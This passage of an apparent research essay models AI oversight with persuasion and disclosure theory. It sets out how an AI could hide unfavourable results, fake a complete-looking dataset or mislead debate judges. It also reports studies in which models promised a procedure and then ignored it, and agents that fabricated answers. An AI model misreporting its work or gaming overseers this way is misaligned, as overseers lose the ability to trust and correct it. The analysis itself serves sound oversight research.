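Hidden tests also needn't hurt the presenter when the overseer can only approve or reject. In the prosecutor example, the judge already convicts at a 50% belief in guilt, and no further test can raise a 0% belief. Both beliefs are credible because the prosecutor has nothing to gain from more testing at either one. The prosecutor can still get 60% of defendants convicted in some equilibrium, however uncertain the judge is about hidden investigations.

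*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) goes further by removing the public first experiment. The sender runs all its experiments in private and chooses what to disclose. In the paper's example, translated to AI oversight, half of the systems are safe, and the overseer approves a system if it believes the system is at least 75% likely to be safe. With full commitment, the sender would use a test that all safe systems and a third of unsafe systems pass, and two thirds of all systems would be approved.

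Suppose that after each test there is a 50% chance that the presenter can run another. It now picks a stricter test, which only a fifth of unsafe systems pass, runs it as often as it can and shows one pass if it gets any. If the test were run only once, a pass would mean an 83% chance of safety. With repeated attempts, a third of unsafe systems eventually pass, so the correct figure is 75%. The overseer makes this correction and still approves two thirds of systems. The stricter test offsets the selective reporting, so the presenter gets as many approvals as before.

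This result seems to conflict with the three-action example, but it uses a weaker definition of equilibrium, which lets the overseer react to unexpected evidence in almost any way. For example, the overseer could treat a system as unsafe after seeing conclusive proof that it is safe, which would deter the presenter from seeking such proof. Dai and colleagues require the overseer to believe conclusive proof, and Arieli and Stewart add a similar requirement in a November 2026 revision. With that requirement, Arieli and Stewart's result for a presenter who wants approval regardless of the facts holds under the same credibility condition that Dai and colleagues use.

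Both papers assume that the receiver knows the probability of each possible number of hidden experiments. An overseer who underestimates how many tests an AI can run will correct too little for unreported tests. If the overseer in Arieli and Stewart's example believed that the presenter had run only one test, the presenter could go back to the easier test and repeat it. Half of the unsafe systems would then win approval, compared with a third under full commitment.

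### Language models as persuaders

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, tested whether language models behave like the sender in the theory. One model tried to persuade another, Llama-3.1-8B, of a claim from existing datasets of human debates and arguments. Llama-3.1-8B rated the claim on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. Across 475 cases, DeepSeek-R1 raised support by 0.23 points with one message and by 1.27 points over three rounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised it by 0.14 and 1.04 points, and GPT-4o by 0.06 and 0.62. All three senders were released in early 2025 or earlier, so current models may well be more persuasive.

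Cheng and You then used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, with the change in opinion as its reward. Its gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points. It also became more persuasive to two models it had not trained against, though only very slightly for one of them.

The sender's score depended only on the receiver's opinion, like the payoff of the prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted. Unlike in the theory, nothing committed the sender to a rule for choosing messages, and the receiver didn't know how the sender chose them. Cheng and You note that gains were larger when the receiver started with medium to high confidence in the claim, and that stronger models varied their messages more. They see both as signs of strategic disclosure, but ordinary rhetoric could produce the same patterns. The results also depended heavily on the receiver. A single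 message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B by 1.48 points, more than six times as far as it moved Llama, which suggests that much of the effect came from how easily each receiver changes its opinion rather than how much information the messages carried.

In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to supply the missing rule within the conversation by having the persuader state how likely it is to be honest. A car seller, for example, might tell the buyer to assume that the seller lies about a bad car 80% of the time. The buyer can use that figure to calculate how much to trust a recommendation. In the example of approving AI systems, the persuader would admit to calling an unsafe system safe three times in seven.

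He and colleagues tested this on 1,000 scenarios with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the persuader, facing models that had been told about Bayesian persuasion. When the persuader knew the other side's prior beliefs and payoffs, the models accepted 98% of messages that spelled out the calculation, 38% of stronger rhetorical appeals and 21% of simple appeals. When both sides had to infer the beliefs and payoffs from the story, the rates were 89%, 74% and 62%. A version of the Bayesian message in everyday language, without explicit calculations, was accepted 98% of the time.

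Much of this advantage may come from the appearance of rigour. In a separate test with 100 scenarios per condition, receivers accepted messages with correct calculations 80% of the time, messages with irrelevant calculations in the same format 75% of the time, and messages with wrong calculations 56% of the time. The receivers evidently noticed many of the errors, but the gap between correct and irrelevant calculations could be chance. He and colleagues also had 25 AI researchers compare messages, and some said the calculations made a message seem authoritative even when they hadn't checked them.

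Stating the odds of lying doesn't commit the persuader to them. It can claim to hide three faults in seven and actually hide all of them. A receiver who believes the claim has allowed for selection and calculated correctly, but has relied on the persuader's own account of how often it lies. The high acceptance rates therefore show how persuasive an admission of partial dishonesty can be, but not that the receivers were right to accept.

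Persuasion can also be useful. In *Efficient Model-agnostic Alignment via Bayesian Persuasion*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, GPT-2, to send larger models information that helped them answer better. They report average improvements of 16.1% in mathematics and 13.7% in programming.

### RLHF as a persuasion game

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, claims that RLHF shapes a model's words into a "persuasion-optimal signal". Shin argues that training rewards what a model writes and not what it does, so the model learns to write whatever makes users believe it complied. Shin asked six models to check fifty files and instructed them to open each one individually. No model did so in any of the 60 sessions in the default condition. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions and then ignored it. Adding an explicit ban on reading files in batches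 raised compliance to at least 90% in four of the six models.

The claim about incentives is plausible, but calling the result persuasion-optimal goes too far. Shin offers that description as an interpretation and does not derive it, and it conflicts with the theory in several ways. An optimal signal is the best a sender can do against a receiver who knows the sender's rule for choosing messages. Raters don't know the model's rule, and their beliefs don't adjust as the model changes, so training can reward messages that are far more misleading than the theory would allow.

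Raters are also not the people who later rely on the model, and a signal designed for one receiver can fail completely with another. The best test for an overseer with a 50% threshold leaves the overseer exactly 50% sure, so a regulator who requires 60% would reject every system. A test designed for the regulator would get half of the systems approved.

Shin's data don't look like optimal persuasion either. An optimal signal has to carry some information, since a message that is the same in every case can't change the mind of anyone who knows the rule. Claude Sonnet 4 made the same promise every time in the default condition, which would work only on someone who takes it at face value. The models' text also didn't convince human readers. Nine people who saw only the text judged sessions from the experiment, and the majority failed to recognise any of the 15 in which the model had followed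 the instructions. If the text had been persuading them of compliance, they should have got those sessions right.

RLHF is closer to a game against a receiver whose beliefs stay fixed, as in the model by Lang and colleagues. It would come closer to Bayesian persuasion if developers regularly measured how often a model's reassurances were false, told the raters, and continued training on their updated judgments. The model would then lose approval whenever its messages became less trustworthy. Even then, in theory, the raters are guaranteed only to do no worse than if they ignored the model.

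## Verifiable disclosure: what an overseer can infer from silence

In Bayesian persuasion, the presenter chooses a test before anyone knows the result. An AI writing a report usually already has its findings when it decides which ones to mention. Economists study this situation with models of verifiable disclosure, where a sender can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. Their best-known result, unraveling, is that under certain conditions the sender has to reveal everything because the overseer interprets silence sceptically.

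### How silence unravels

Suppose an AI has a report that proves the quality of a program, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The AI wants the judge's estimate of that quality to be as high as possible. If every AI stayed silent, the judge would estimate 0.5, the average. An AI with a program better than 0.5 would therefore show its report. Silence would then mean a quality between 0 and 0.5, and the judge's estimate for a silent AI would fall to 0.25. AIs with programs between 0.25 and 0.5 would now prefer to show their reports, which would lower the estimate for silent AIs to 0.125, and so on. In the end, only an AI with a program of quality 0 has nothing to gain from showing its report, so the judge infers from silence that the quality is 0.

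Vague statements unravel in the same way. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers can infer that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves the result for a salesman who has many pieces of data and may make any true statement about them. The salesman can always show everything, so he will say something else only if it leaves the buyer with an estimate at least as high as the full data would. Since no estimate is too low, and a buyer who reasons correctly can't overestimate on average, no estimate can be too high either. The buyer therefore learns everything relevant.

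The result requires that the judge know the presenter has the evidence, know which conclusion the presenter wants, and be able to verify what the presenter shows. Disclosure must also be costless. The judge must be able to verify completeness as well as accuracy, since Milgrom's buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know."

### When the presenter may have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information that would affect only their share price. He argued that they can do so because investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. An AI can similarly withhold a bad result when its overseer can't tell whether it found one or found nothing.

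Let p be the chance that the AI has no evidence, and let T be the quality below which an AI with evidence hides it. Silent AIs are then of two kinds. Those with no evidence have programs of average quality 0.5, and those hiding evidence have programs of average quality T/2. An AI with a program of quality exactly T must be indifferent between speaking and silence, so T is also the judge's estimate after silence. The general equation in Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, becomes

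$$T=\frac{p\cdot\tfrac12+(1-p)\,T\cdot\tfrac{T}{2}}{p+(1-p)\,T}\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad T=\frac{\sqrt p}{1+\sqrt p}$$

| Chance that the AI has evidence | It hides everything below | Share of silent AIs that are hiding something | Average underestimate for an AI with no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% | 0.26 |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% | 0.41 |

As the AI becomes more likely to have evidence, it hides evidence less often, but the judge gives a lower estimate when the AI really has none. If the chance that the AI has evidence is 99%, the judge values the program of an AI without evidence at 0.09, even though such a program is worth 0.5 on average.

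The judge has to know p, the probability that the AI has evidence, to get these estimates right. Suppose the judge believes that p is 50% when it is actually 90%. The judge estimates 0.41 when the AI is silent, so the AI hides everything below that, and the true average when it is silent is 0.27. If the judge makes the opposite mistake, the estimate is 0.24 and the true average is 0.43.

It may also matter whether the sender is ignorant by accident or by choice. In *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026), the sender investigates in secret and has a limited ability to misreport the findings. The receiver is as sceptical as possible and, in equilibrium, learns everything the sender discovered. Scepticism may therefore work better on an AI that could have looked for the evidence than on one that had no way to find it.

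### When the judge doesn't know what the presenter wants

Assuming the worst about silence helps only if the judge knows what the worst would be. Suppose every AI has evidence, but half of them want a high estimate and half want a low one, and the judge can't tell which is which. The first group hides low qualities and the second hides high ones. If each AI can only show its whole report or say nothing, the average quality behind silence is 0.5, whatever estimate the judge assigns to silence. Half of the evidence therefore stays hidden, and the judge can't uncover it by reasoning further.

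An AI seeking approval would hide its failures, but one trying to conceal a dangerous ability would hide its best results. A result missing from a test of abilities could therefore come from either kind of AI.

### When evidence is costly to show or check

If the judge can't verify anything, an AI with a terrible program can claim a quality of 1, so the judge learns nothing from its claims. Grossman's remedy is a warranty. A car seller may be unable to prove how well a car is built, but can promise to pay if it breaks down, and buyers will suspect the car is poorly built if the seller refuses to offer full cover. A rough equivalent for an AI would be a reward that depends on whether its program later fails, provided failures appear soon enough to train on.

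Some evidence can be verified in principle but takes too much effort to explain. Grossman points out that a doctor who wanted to explain their contribution to ulcer research to a patient might have to teach the patient four years of medicine. An AI might have the same trouble with a proof or a large codebase, and training that penalises long answers may further discourage it from explaining.

If showing the report carries a fixed penalty c, the AI shows it only when the quality minus c is at least the overseer's estimate when the AI stays silent. With quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, the quality threshold T satisfies T − c = T/2, so T = 2c. With a penalty of 0.1, the AI hides reports with quality below 0.2, and with a penalty of 0.5 or more it never shows any.

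The cost of disclosure may differ between AIs. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) study a sender that knows its own cost and a receiver that doesn't. Their model includes Dye's as the case where the cost is either zero or infinite. They show that full disclosure is still possible as long as the cost never exceeds the value that disclosure would prove. For example, full disclosure still holds if the cost is a tenth of the program's quality. By contrast, *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) finds that any positive cost rules out full disclosure when the sender can hide the age of its information. Each additional period of age reduces the information's value by less, so past some age, proving how old it is is no longer worth the cost.

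Silence is also harder to interpret when the overseer doesn't know the cost of disclosure. With a fixed cost of 0.2, the AI hides everything below 0.4 and speaks 60% of the time. Now suppose the cost is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4, which gives the same average. The AI then hides everything below 0.28 when the cost is 0 and everything below 0.68 when it is 0.4, so it speaks 52% of the time overall. One AI may therefore report a quality of 0.3 while another says nothing about a quality of 0.6. Bertomeu and colleagues find evidence of varying costs in companies' earnings forecasts, which contain many negative surprises that the classic models would rule out.

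### Large bodies of data

So far the AI has had one report to show or hide. With a large dataset, it can do better by disclosing a subset that looks complete. In Gao's model, the sender claims that the world is in a better state than it is, then drops observations until the rest look like data from that better state.

One of Gao's examples is a forecasting algorithm that is either good or bad at predicting rain. Suppose the presenter has 900 forecasts from the bad one:

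| Forecast and weather | Good algorithm | Bad algorithm | The presenter's 900 forecasts | The 600 it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry forecast, dry day | 60% | 40% | 360 | 360 |
| Rain forecast, rainy day | 20% | 20% | 180 | 120 |
| Rain forecast, dry day | 10% | 30% | 270 | 60 |
| Dry forecast, rainy day | 10% | 10% | 90 | 60 |

The 600 forecasts match the good algorithm exactly, including 120 mistakes. The presenter has even dropped 60 correct forecasts to get the proportions right. The judge cannot tell from the record that anything is missing. The judge's only defence is to ask how much data the presenter could have had, since a presenter needs 1.5 times as much data to imitate the good algorithm as one who really has it.

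Suppose the judge starts at even odds and knows that presenters have up to 1,200 forecasts, most often around 600. After seeing a record of 600 that fits the good algorithm, a selection-aware judge is 57% sure that the algorithm is good. A record of 800 or more is conclusive, because faking it would take at least 1,200 forecasts. But with a record of fewer than 400, the probability falls to 4/13, or 31%. So an honest presenter with a good algorithm and only 300 forecasts leaves the judge more doubtful than at the start, even though it showed everything. A selection-naive judge would be almost certain that the algorithm was good in all three cases.

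Gao shows that the amount of extra data needed depends only on the outcome that most favours the good state over the bad one. In this example, that outcome is a correct forecast of a dry day, which the good algorithm produces 1.5 times as often as the bad one. Recording the weather in more detail would help the judge only if it revealed an outcome with a higher ratio. This is a problem for overseeing AI systems that can easily generate test results, because an AI with plenty of data can discard a third of it and still have enough left.

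An overseer may also be unable to settle the matter with any amount of data. Jiang (2022), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, considers a hedge fund that trades privately before it opens to investors. The fund can leave out the early part of its record but not individual weeks, and investors don't know when it began trading. However long a record it shows, there could be an earlier run of losses. An AI agent that reports its work only since its last restart would raise the same doubt.

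Knowing exactly how much data exists solves the problem only if the judge can read it all. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only k of the available observations. In equilibrium, the salesman shows the k best, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. The same thing happened in the earlier example of three passes chosen from ten tests, where the aware judge wasn't fooled but learned almost nothing.

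### When the judge can only approve or reject

Unraveling also relies on the judge responding to small differences in quality. Each AI speaks because this raises the judge's estimate a little, but an overseer who can only approve or reject rewards an excellent program no more than a good one.

Suppose the overseer approves a program if its expected quality is at least 0.75. If every AI revealed its program's exact quality, the overseer would approve a quarter of the programs. But an AI can also say that its program's quality is "at least 0.5" whenever that is true. If every AI that can truthfully say this does so, their programs have an average quality of 0.75, and the overseer approves all of them, which is half of all programs. AIs with excellent programs have no reason to reveal more, and AIs with programs below 0.5 can't truthfully make the statement. The approved programs only just meet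 the standard on average, so the overseer gains nothing from the reports.

Half is also the most that a presenter could achieve with full commitment. Titova and Zhang (2025) prove in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that if the receiver has two actions and quality varies continuously, some equilibrium with verifiable messages always gives the sender its commitment payoff. When an overseer approves or rejects, an AI can therefore do as well without commitment as the sender in Bayesian persuasion does with it.

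The result fails in the earlier example, where systems were either safe or unsafe. There the best test let 3/7 of the unsafe systems through. A presenter that knows a system is unsafe won't accept a 4/7 chance of rejection if a vaguer report would win approval. The overseer expects this, so it rejects every vague report and approves only the 30% of systems that come with proof of safety. When there are many levels of quality, the presenter can group them instead of randomising.

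With more than two actions, the sender's best grouping can give some lower qualities a better outcome than higher ones. Titova and Zhang discuss a case where the receiver's three actions are worth 0, 1 and 3 to the sender. As in the earlier example of hidden tests, these could be rejection, limited release and full release. The overseer rejects if expected quality is below 1/3, grants full release if it is above 2/3, and grants limited release in between, with ties broken in the sender's favor. The sender does best by grouping qualities between 0.17 and 0.23 with everything from 0.44 up. This group averages exactly 2/3, so all of it gets full release, while qualities between 0.23 and 0.44 get only limited release. The sender earns 2.08 on average, compared with 1.33 under full disclosure, and again needs no commitment.

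These are the sender's best equilibria, but others exist. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) finds that the same situation can have an equilibrium with full disclosure, another with much more withholding, and others with every payoff in between. According to *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026), most of the literature selects the equilibria that are best for the receiver. The paper instead examines which equilibria survive when groups of sender types can change strategy together. This approach seems to suit a trained model better, because a single training update can change how the model reports on both good and bad programs.

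### Which premises hold for an AI under oversight

When the AI is more capable than its overseer, the premise least likely to hold is that the judge knows what evidence the presenter has. An overseer who asks for flaws in a proof doesn't know how many the AI found. If the AI reports none, it may have found none, found some and kept quiet, or come across one without recognising it. The AuditBench investigator that misread a direct description of a model's hidden behaviour is an example of the last. In Dye's model, an AI that overlooks a flaw looks the same as one with no evidence, and the overseer needs to know how often either happens. That rate probably changes with every new AI model and every kind of task.

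For some kinds of evidence, an overseer can make sure it knows what the AI has. If it orders ten tests of a program the AI wrote and has a log of them that the AI can't edit, it knows that the AI chose not to show any missing result. It can then assume that a missing result is unfavorable, which gives the AI a reason to disclose all but the worst results. The overseer can't make the same inference about problems the AI noticed while writing the program, because it doesn't know whether the AI noticed any.

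The judge also needs to know the AI's goals, and a model trained with RLHF to win approval may still have other goals. Economic models may describe those goals badly. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that classical game theory assumes that every player has the same kind of beliefs and desires, and that this assumption fails when one player is an AI.

Verification works for tests that an overseer can rerun, but less well for a model's account of its own reasoning or for transcripts that an agent can edit, as in the incident at OpenAI.

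Even where all these premises hold, unraveling takes place only if the AI pays a price for silence. Each step of the argument happened because the judge lowered its estimate after seeing who had spoken. Raters who keep giving silence a neutral 0.5 will teach a model to hide everything below 0.5, and there the process stops. For it to continue, somebody has to find out that the average quality behind silence is now 0.25, tell the raters and train the model again. After three such corrections, the threshold would be about 0.06. (Whether people are naturally sceptical enough of silence is a question for the later section on human judges.)

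### What scepticism costs

An overseer who doesn't know any of this might treat every silence as proof of the worst, which in the uniform example means estimating the program's value at 0. The AI then has no reason to hide anything, so the overseer learns everything the AI can prove. But every AI without evidence also gets an estimate of 0, even though its program is worth 0.5 on average.

How much this matters depends on how often AIs have evidence. Suppose the overseer wants to minimise the average squared error of its estimates:

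| Estimate given to silence | Error if the AI has evidence 50% of the time | Error if the AI has evidence 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (assume the worst) | 0.167 | 0.033 |
| 0.5 (treat silence as neutral) | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| Dye's threshold (0.41 or 0.24) | 0.057 | 0.019 |

Assuming the worst beats treating silence as neutral only if AIs have evidence more than six times in seven. Dye's threshold does best in both columns, and no other fixed estimate for silence would do better, even if the overseer could announce it in advance. But it requires knowing how often AIs have evidence, which is what the overseer is missing. (The section on oversight rules considers burdens of proof that the overseer fixes in advance.)

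Blanket scepticism could also train an AI to fabricate evidence. If training penalises silence, a model with nothing to show can improve its score by looking harder for evidence, which is useful, or by inventing some. Inventing evidence may be easier when the overseer can't verify it. Agents have fabricated answers when they couldn't open a file, and penalising them for admitting that they found nothing would add to the incentive to fabricate.

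Distrust can do harm even when the presenter does speak. *Four Bridges* (2026) describes a game in which one AI agent knows of a deadly room and can warn the others. In the 79 runs where the informed agent was honest, 44% of the agents that expressed scepticism about its warnings entered the room, compared with 21% of those that didn't. The gap was larger for some models, such as Claude Sonnet 5, at 75% against 10%. Scepticism wasn't randomly assigned, so something else about the sceptical agents could explain part of the difference. The group's plan had already sent only 15 of the 237 uninformed agents to that room when the first warning arrived, and those 15 were less sceptical than the rest, so the plan probably doesn't explain it.

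## Whether an opposing presenter corrects for selection

In the disclosure models, the judge has to work out alone what a silent presenter might be hiding. In debate, an opponent takes on that job and gains by showing what the presenter left out. If this works, the judge doesn't need to correct for selection.

In the earlier example of ten software tests, a faulty program passes six and fails four, and a naive judge who sees three chosen passes puts the probability that it is sound at 77%. Suppose an opponent who wants the program rejected also has the ten results, and both sides can show as many as they like. The presenter shows the six passes and the opponent shows the four failures. Each selection is one-sided, but together they include all ten results, so the naive judge correctly puts the probability that the program is sound at 4%.

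This changes if each side can show only a limited amount of evidence. Suppose half of all programs are sound, each side may show at most three results, and the judge approves any program that seems at least 70% likely to be sound.

| What the naive judge sees | Sound programs approved | Faulty programs approved | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three passes from a single presenter | 100% | 99% | 51% |
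| Up to three results from each side | 35% | 0.6% | 67% |
| All ten results | 74% | 5% | 84% |

The opponent prevents almost every wrongful approval but causes many wrongful rejections. A program with nine passes and one failure is 91% likely to be sound, but a judge who sees only three of the passes and the failure would put the chance at 46%. The judge would need to allow each side six results to make the same decisions as with the full record.

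### When competition brings out the evidence

The economists Milgrom and Roberts (1985) asked in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* whether competition between interested parties makes up for a judge's limitations. They concluded that a sophisticated judge who knows the relevant variables and what the parties want may not need competition, and that competition isn't generally enough for a judge who is unsophisticated or badly informed. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, the judge needs less sophistication and less prior knowledge.

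An opposing presenter corrects for selection if each side has all the evidence and can show it, and the judge reads it correctly. If the judge is about to overvalue a program, the opponent prefers the true value and can get it by showing all the evidence, which leaves no selection to correct for. If the judge is about to undervalue the program, the presenter who wants a high value can do the same. Two presenters who both wanted a high value would have no reason to correct an overestimate.

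A judge facing opposed speakers can also rely much less on the third assumption, knowledge of the presenter. Lipman and Seppi (1995), in *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability*, study speakers who can prove only some of their claims. If the judge knows only that the speakers' preferences conflict, the speakers need surprisingly little ability to prove things for the judge to reach full and correct conclusions. The judge still isn't naive, because it draws inferences from what the speakers say.

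Competition also limits how far a lone presenter can steer the overseer in Bayesian persuasion. In the earlier example, 30 safe and 30 unsafe systems out of every 100 pass the presenter's best test, and the overseer, who needs to be at least 50% sure that a system is safe, approves all 60. An opponent who wants rejections can add a test that proves one of the 30 safe systems is safe, which leaves 29 safe and 30 unsafe. The overseer then rejects all 59, and approvals fall from 60 to one. The presenter can regain approval for the other 58 by exposing one unsafe system, and so on. Whenever the overseer is still unsure about a system, one side gains by revealing more, so the process stops only when the overseer knows which 30 systems are safe.

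This argument lets each side run any test it likes. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, show that without such a condition, the effect of competition is ambiguous. In their model, the senders start out knowing no more than the receiver. Competing senders reveal at least as much as colluding ones, whatever their preferences, if and only if each sender can produce any more informative outcome on its own by adding to what the others reveal. An opponent without access to the system under test doesn't meet this condition. Wu and Ye (2021), in a laboratory study also titled *Competition in Persuasion*, found that two competing senders revealed more information in total than a single sender.

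*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (Froeb and Kobayashi, 1996) comes closest to the case of a selection-naive judge. In its model of a civil trial, both sides pay to produce statistical evidence and then present a subset of it. The jury has a prior bias and treats the selected evidence as a random sample. It still reaches the decision it would have made with full information, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

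A simple contest shows how two selective records can balance. Suppose a program passes a share p of all possible tests, and each test costs c to run. The presenter shows H passes and the opponent shows T failures. The judge estimates the pass rate from what it sees, but its bias has the same effect as a extra passes and b extra failures:

$$E=\frac{H+a}{M}\qquad\text{where}\qquad M=H+T+a+b$$

The presenter gains E and the opponent loses E. On average, a pass takes 1/p tests to find and a failure takes 1/(1 − p). Each side keeps producing until the next item costs as much as it gains:

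$$\frac{T+b}{M^2}=\frac{c}{p}\qquad\qquad\frac{H+a}{M^2}=\frac{c}{1-p}$$

Dividing the second equation by the first gives (H + a)/(T + b) = p/(1 − p), so E = p. The naive judge's estimate is correct because evidence for the truth takes less effort to find. If the program passes 60% of tests, a pass takes two thirds as much effort to find as a failure, and the presenter shows correspondingly more passes. The bias also cancels, because the side it favours produces less evidence. But if the bias is so strong that the favoured side produces nothing, that side can't cut back any further, and the rest of the bias remains.

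An overseer could also investigate for itself instead of listening to two sides. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) finds the adversarial procedure strictly better than investigating alone, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from placing the burden of proof on one side, which requires an arbitrator who draws the right inference when that side fails to meet it.

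### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model AI debate with a selection-naive judge. Their model, feature debate, generalises the digit experiment by replacing pixels with features of the world. Each feature is a number from 0 to 1, and the question is the value of some function f of the features, also from 0 to 1. Both debaters know every feature. They give answers a₁ and a₂, then take turns revealing one feature at a time, for N turns each.

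The judge knows how likely each possible world is and calculates f̂, the expected value of f given the revealed features. The first debater's reward is

$$u_1=|\hat f-a_2|-|\hat f-a_1|$$

and the second debater's is the negative of this, so each wants to be closer to the judge's final belief. Debaters can't profitably lie about a feature because the judge can check one. In a footnote, Kovařík and Carey say that the judge ignores the possibility that debaters select evidence strategically. So the judge reads perfectly but makes no allowance for selection.

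The debate produces the correct answer if that answer depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal all of them in its own turns. f̂ then equals the true value whatever the opponent does. The reasoning is the same as for opposed parties who can show everything, except that here there is an explicit limit on how much they can show. If the answer depends on N + 1 features, the error can reach 1, the largest possible, and for some questions it averages ½.

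Some questions are unfair because one side needs more turns than the other to make its case. Suppose a program is secure only if all eleven of its parts are, each part has a 1% chance of being secure, and each debater has ten turns. In fact, all eleven parts are secure. The honest debater shows ten of them, while the opponent talks about something irrelevant. A naive judge still gives the program a 1% chance of being secure. A selection-aware judge would notice that the opponent never showed an insecure part, even though a single one would have won the debate.

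Debates can also be unstable. In an eleven-step calculation where every sign error reverses the sign of the result, the sign is right only if the number of errors is even. If each step has a 50% chance of containing an error, the judge stays at 50% until it has seen all eleven steps. If each debater has ten turns, either can keep the judge from seeing them all by staying quiet about the calculation, because the other can't show all eleven alone. Both therefore do best by answering 50%, although the correct answer is always 0% or 100%. If errors are rare, the judge instead swings between confident beliefs, which gives an advantage to whoever speaks last. With errors in 1% of steps, the judge is about 91% sure that the sign is wrong after seeing one error, and about 92% sure that it is right after seeing a second.

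A dishonest debater can also distract the judge. It might show that a program contains a command to delete files, and the honest debater must then show that the command runs only in an empty folder. If each such problem takes three turns to explain, an honest debater with ten turns can address three but not a fourth. The judge then runs out of patience and may side with the dishonest debater.

Kovařík and Carey propose checking whether reversing the speaking order changes the result, which doesn't require knowing the truth. If optimal play leads the judge to final beliefs that differ by δ depending on who speaks last, the worst-case error is at least δ/2. A large difference therefore means the worst-case error is large, but that error can also be large when the difference is small.

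### A few strong items against many weak ones

Kovařík and Carey also work out what happens when the items are independent of each other, given the true answer. Each item i has a weight in log-odds:

$$\text{ev}_i=\log\frac{P(\text{item }i\mid S)}{P(\text{item }i\mid F)}$$

S and F again stand for a sound and a faulty program, and the logarithm is the natural one. Bayes' rule then becomes addition: the judge starts with the prior log-odds p₀ and adds the weight of each item it sees. Each debater does best by showing its N strongest items. Write Ev↑ and Ev↓ for the total strength of the items shown for and against soundness, and R↑ and R↓ for the total strength of the items left over on each side. The judge's final log-odds, and those that all the evidence supports, are

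$$L_{\text{judge}}=p_0+\text{Ev}^{\uparrow}-\text{Ev}^{\downarrow}\qquad\qquad L_{\text{all}}=p_0+(\text{Ev}^{\uparrow}+R^{\uparrow})-(\text{Ev}^{\downarrow}+R^{\downarrow})$$

Subtracting gives the error:

$$L_{\text{judge}}-L_{\text{all}}=R^{\downarrow}-R^{\uparrow}$$

The debate is accurate if the leftover evidence on the two sides happens to balance, even if there is a lot of it.

Suppose the prior odds are even, so p₀ = 0. Two impressive security reviews favour soundness with a weight of +2 each, and thirty minor warnings count against it with a weight of −0.2 each. All the evidence together gives 4 − 6 = −2, or a probability of about 12% that the program is sound.

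| Turns for each side | Judge's log-odds | Judge's probability that the program is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 − 0.4 = 3.6 | 97% |
| 10 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 88% |
| 20 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 50% |
| 30 | 4 − 6 = −2 | 12% |

With two turns each, the evidence that neither presenter has shown is 28 warnings. Their combined strength is 5.6, which is exactly the judge's error. A presenter with no opponent would have brought the judge to 98%, so the opponent lowered the estimate by only about one percentage point. The opponent needs more than 20 turns to bring the judge below 50%.

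Kovařík and Carey prove that, in debates like this one, both sides do best by giving the answer the judge will end up with. Two well-trained debaters would therefore both say 97%, so their agreement wouldn't be good evidence that the answer is right. Reversing the speaking order wouldn't reveal the problem either, because each side shows the same items whether it speaks first or second.

A judge who knew that there were 32 relevant items could at least see that the debate had left the answer very uncertain. In a third round, the presenter would have nothing left to show, while the opponent would produce another warning of strength 0.2. If each side shows its strongest items first, the 27 unseen items could only be warnings of strength 0.2 or less, and the right answer would lie between 12% and 97%. But a judge of an AI system's work usually doesn't know how many relevant items there are.

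Short debates don't always favour the presenter. In the ten-test example, failures are the stronger evidence, so a limit of three results hurts sound programs. The warnings example also assumes the warnings are independent. If all thirty came from one unreliable scanner, they would count for much less in total, and 97% might be closer to the truth.

A more serious objection is that real debaters can make general claims. The opponent could say in a single turn that there are thirty warnings and that together they outweigh the two reviews. If this were false, the presenter could dispute it, and the judge could check part of it. Kovařík and Carey consider such high-level claims critical to debate's success. Feature debate leaves them out, so it probably makes debate look worse than it is. But when a debater makes such a claim, the judge has to rely on the other side to find any flaw in it, and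 the other side can't do this when the arguments are obfuscated.

### Exposure that expires and exposure that moves

*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) studies how an institution should divide attention between two advocates when it can't force either to disclose anything. One advocate wants the receiver's estimate to be high and the other wants it low. Each has its own pool of true observations. The receiver averages the observations the advocates show, weighting each by its exposure, and doesn't correct for selection.

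In their example, both pools come from the same population, where 20% of observations are 9 and 80% are 4, so the true mean is 5. Suppose both sides get equal exposure, every observation has its own slot, and the slot stays empty if its owner withholds the observation. The advocate for a high estimate shows its nines, which fill a fifth of its slots. The other shows its fours, which fill four fifths. At an estimate of c, the upward and downward pulls balance when

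$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac15\,(9-c)=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac45\,(c-4)$$

which gives c = 5, the correct answer. The two sides had equal opportunities but didn't speak equally often.

If an advocate can move the exposure of withheld observations to the ones it shows, each side fills its half of the display. The nines then count as much as the fours despite being rare, and the average becomes 6.5.

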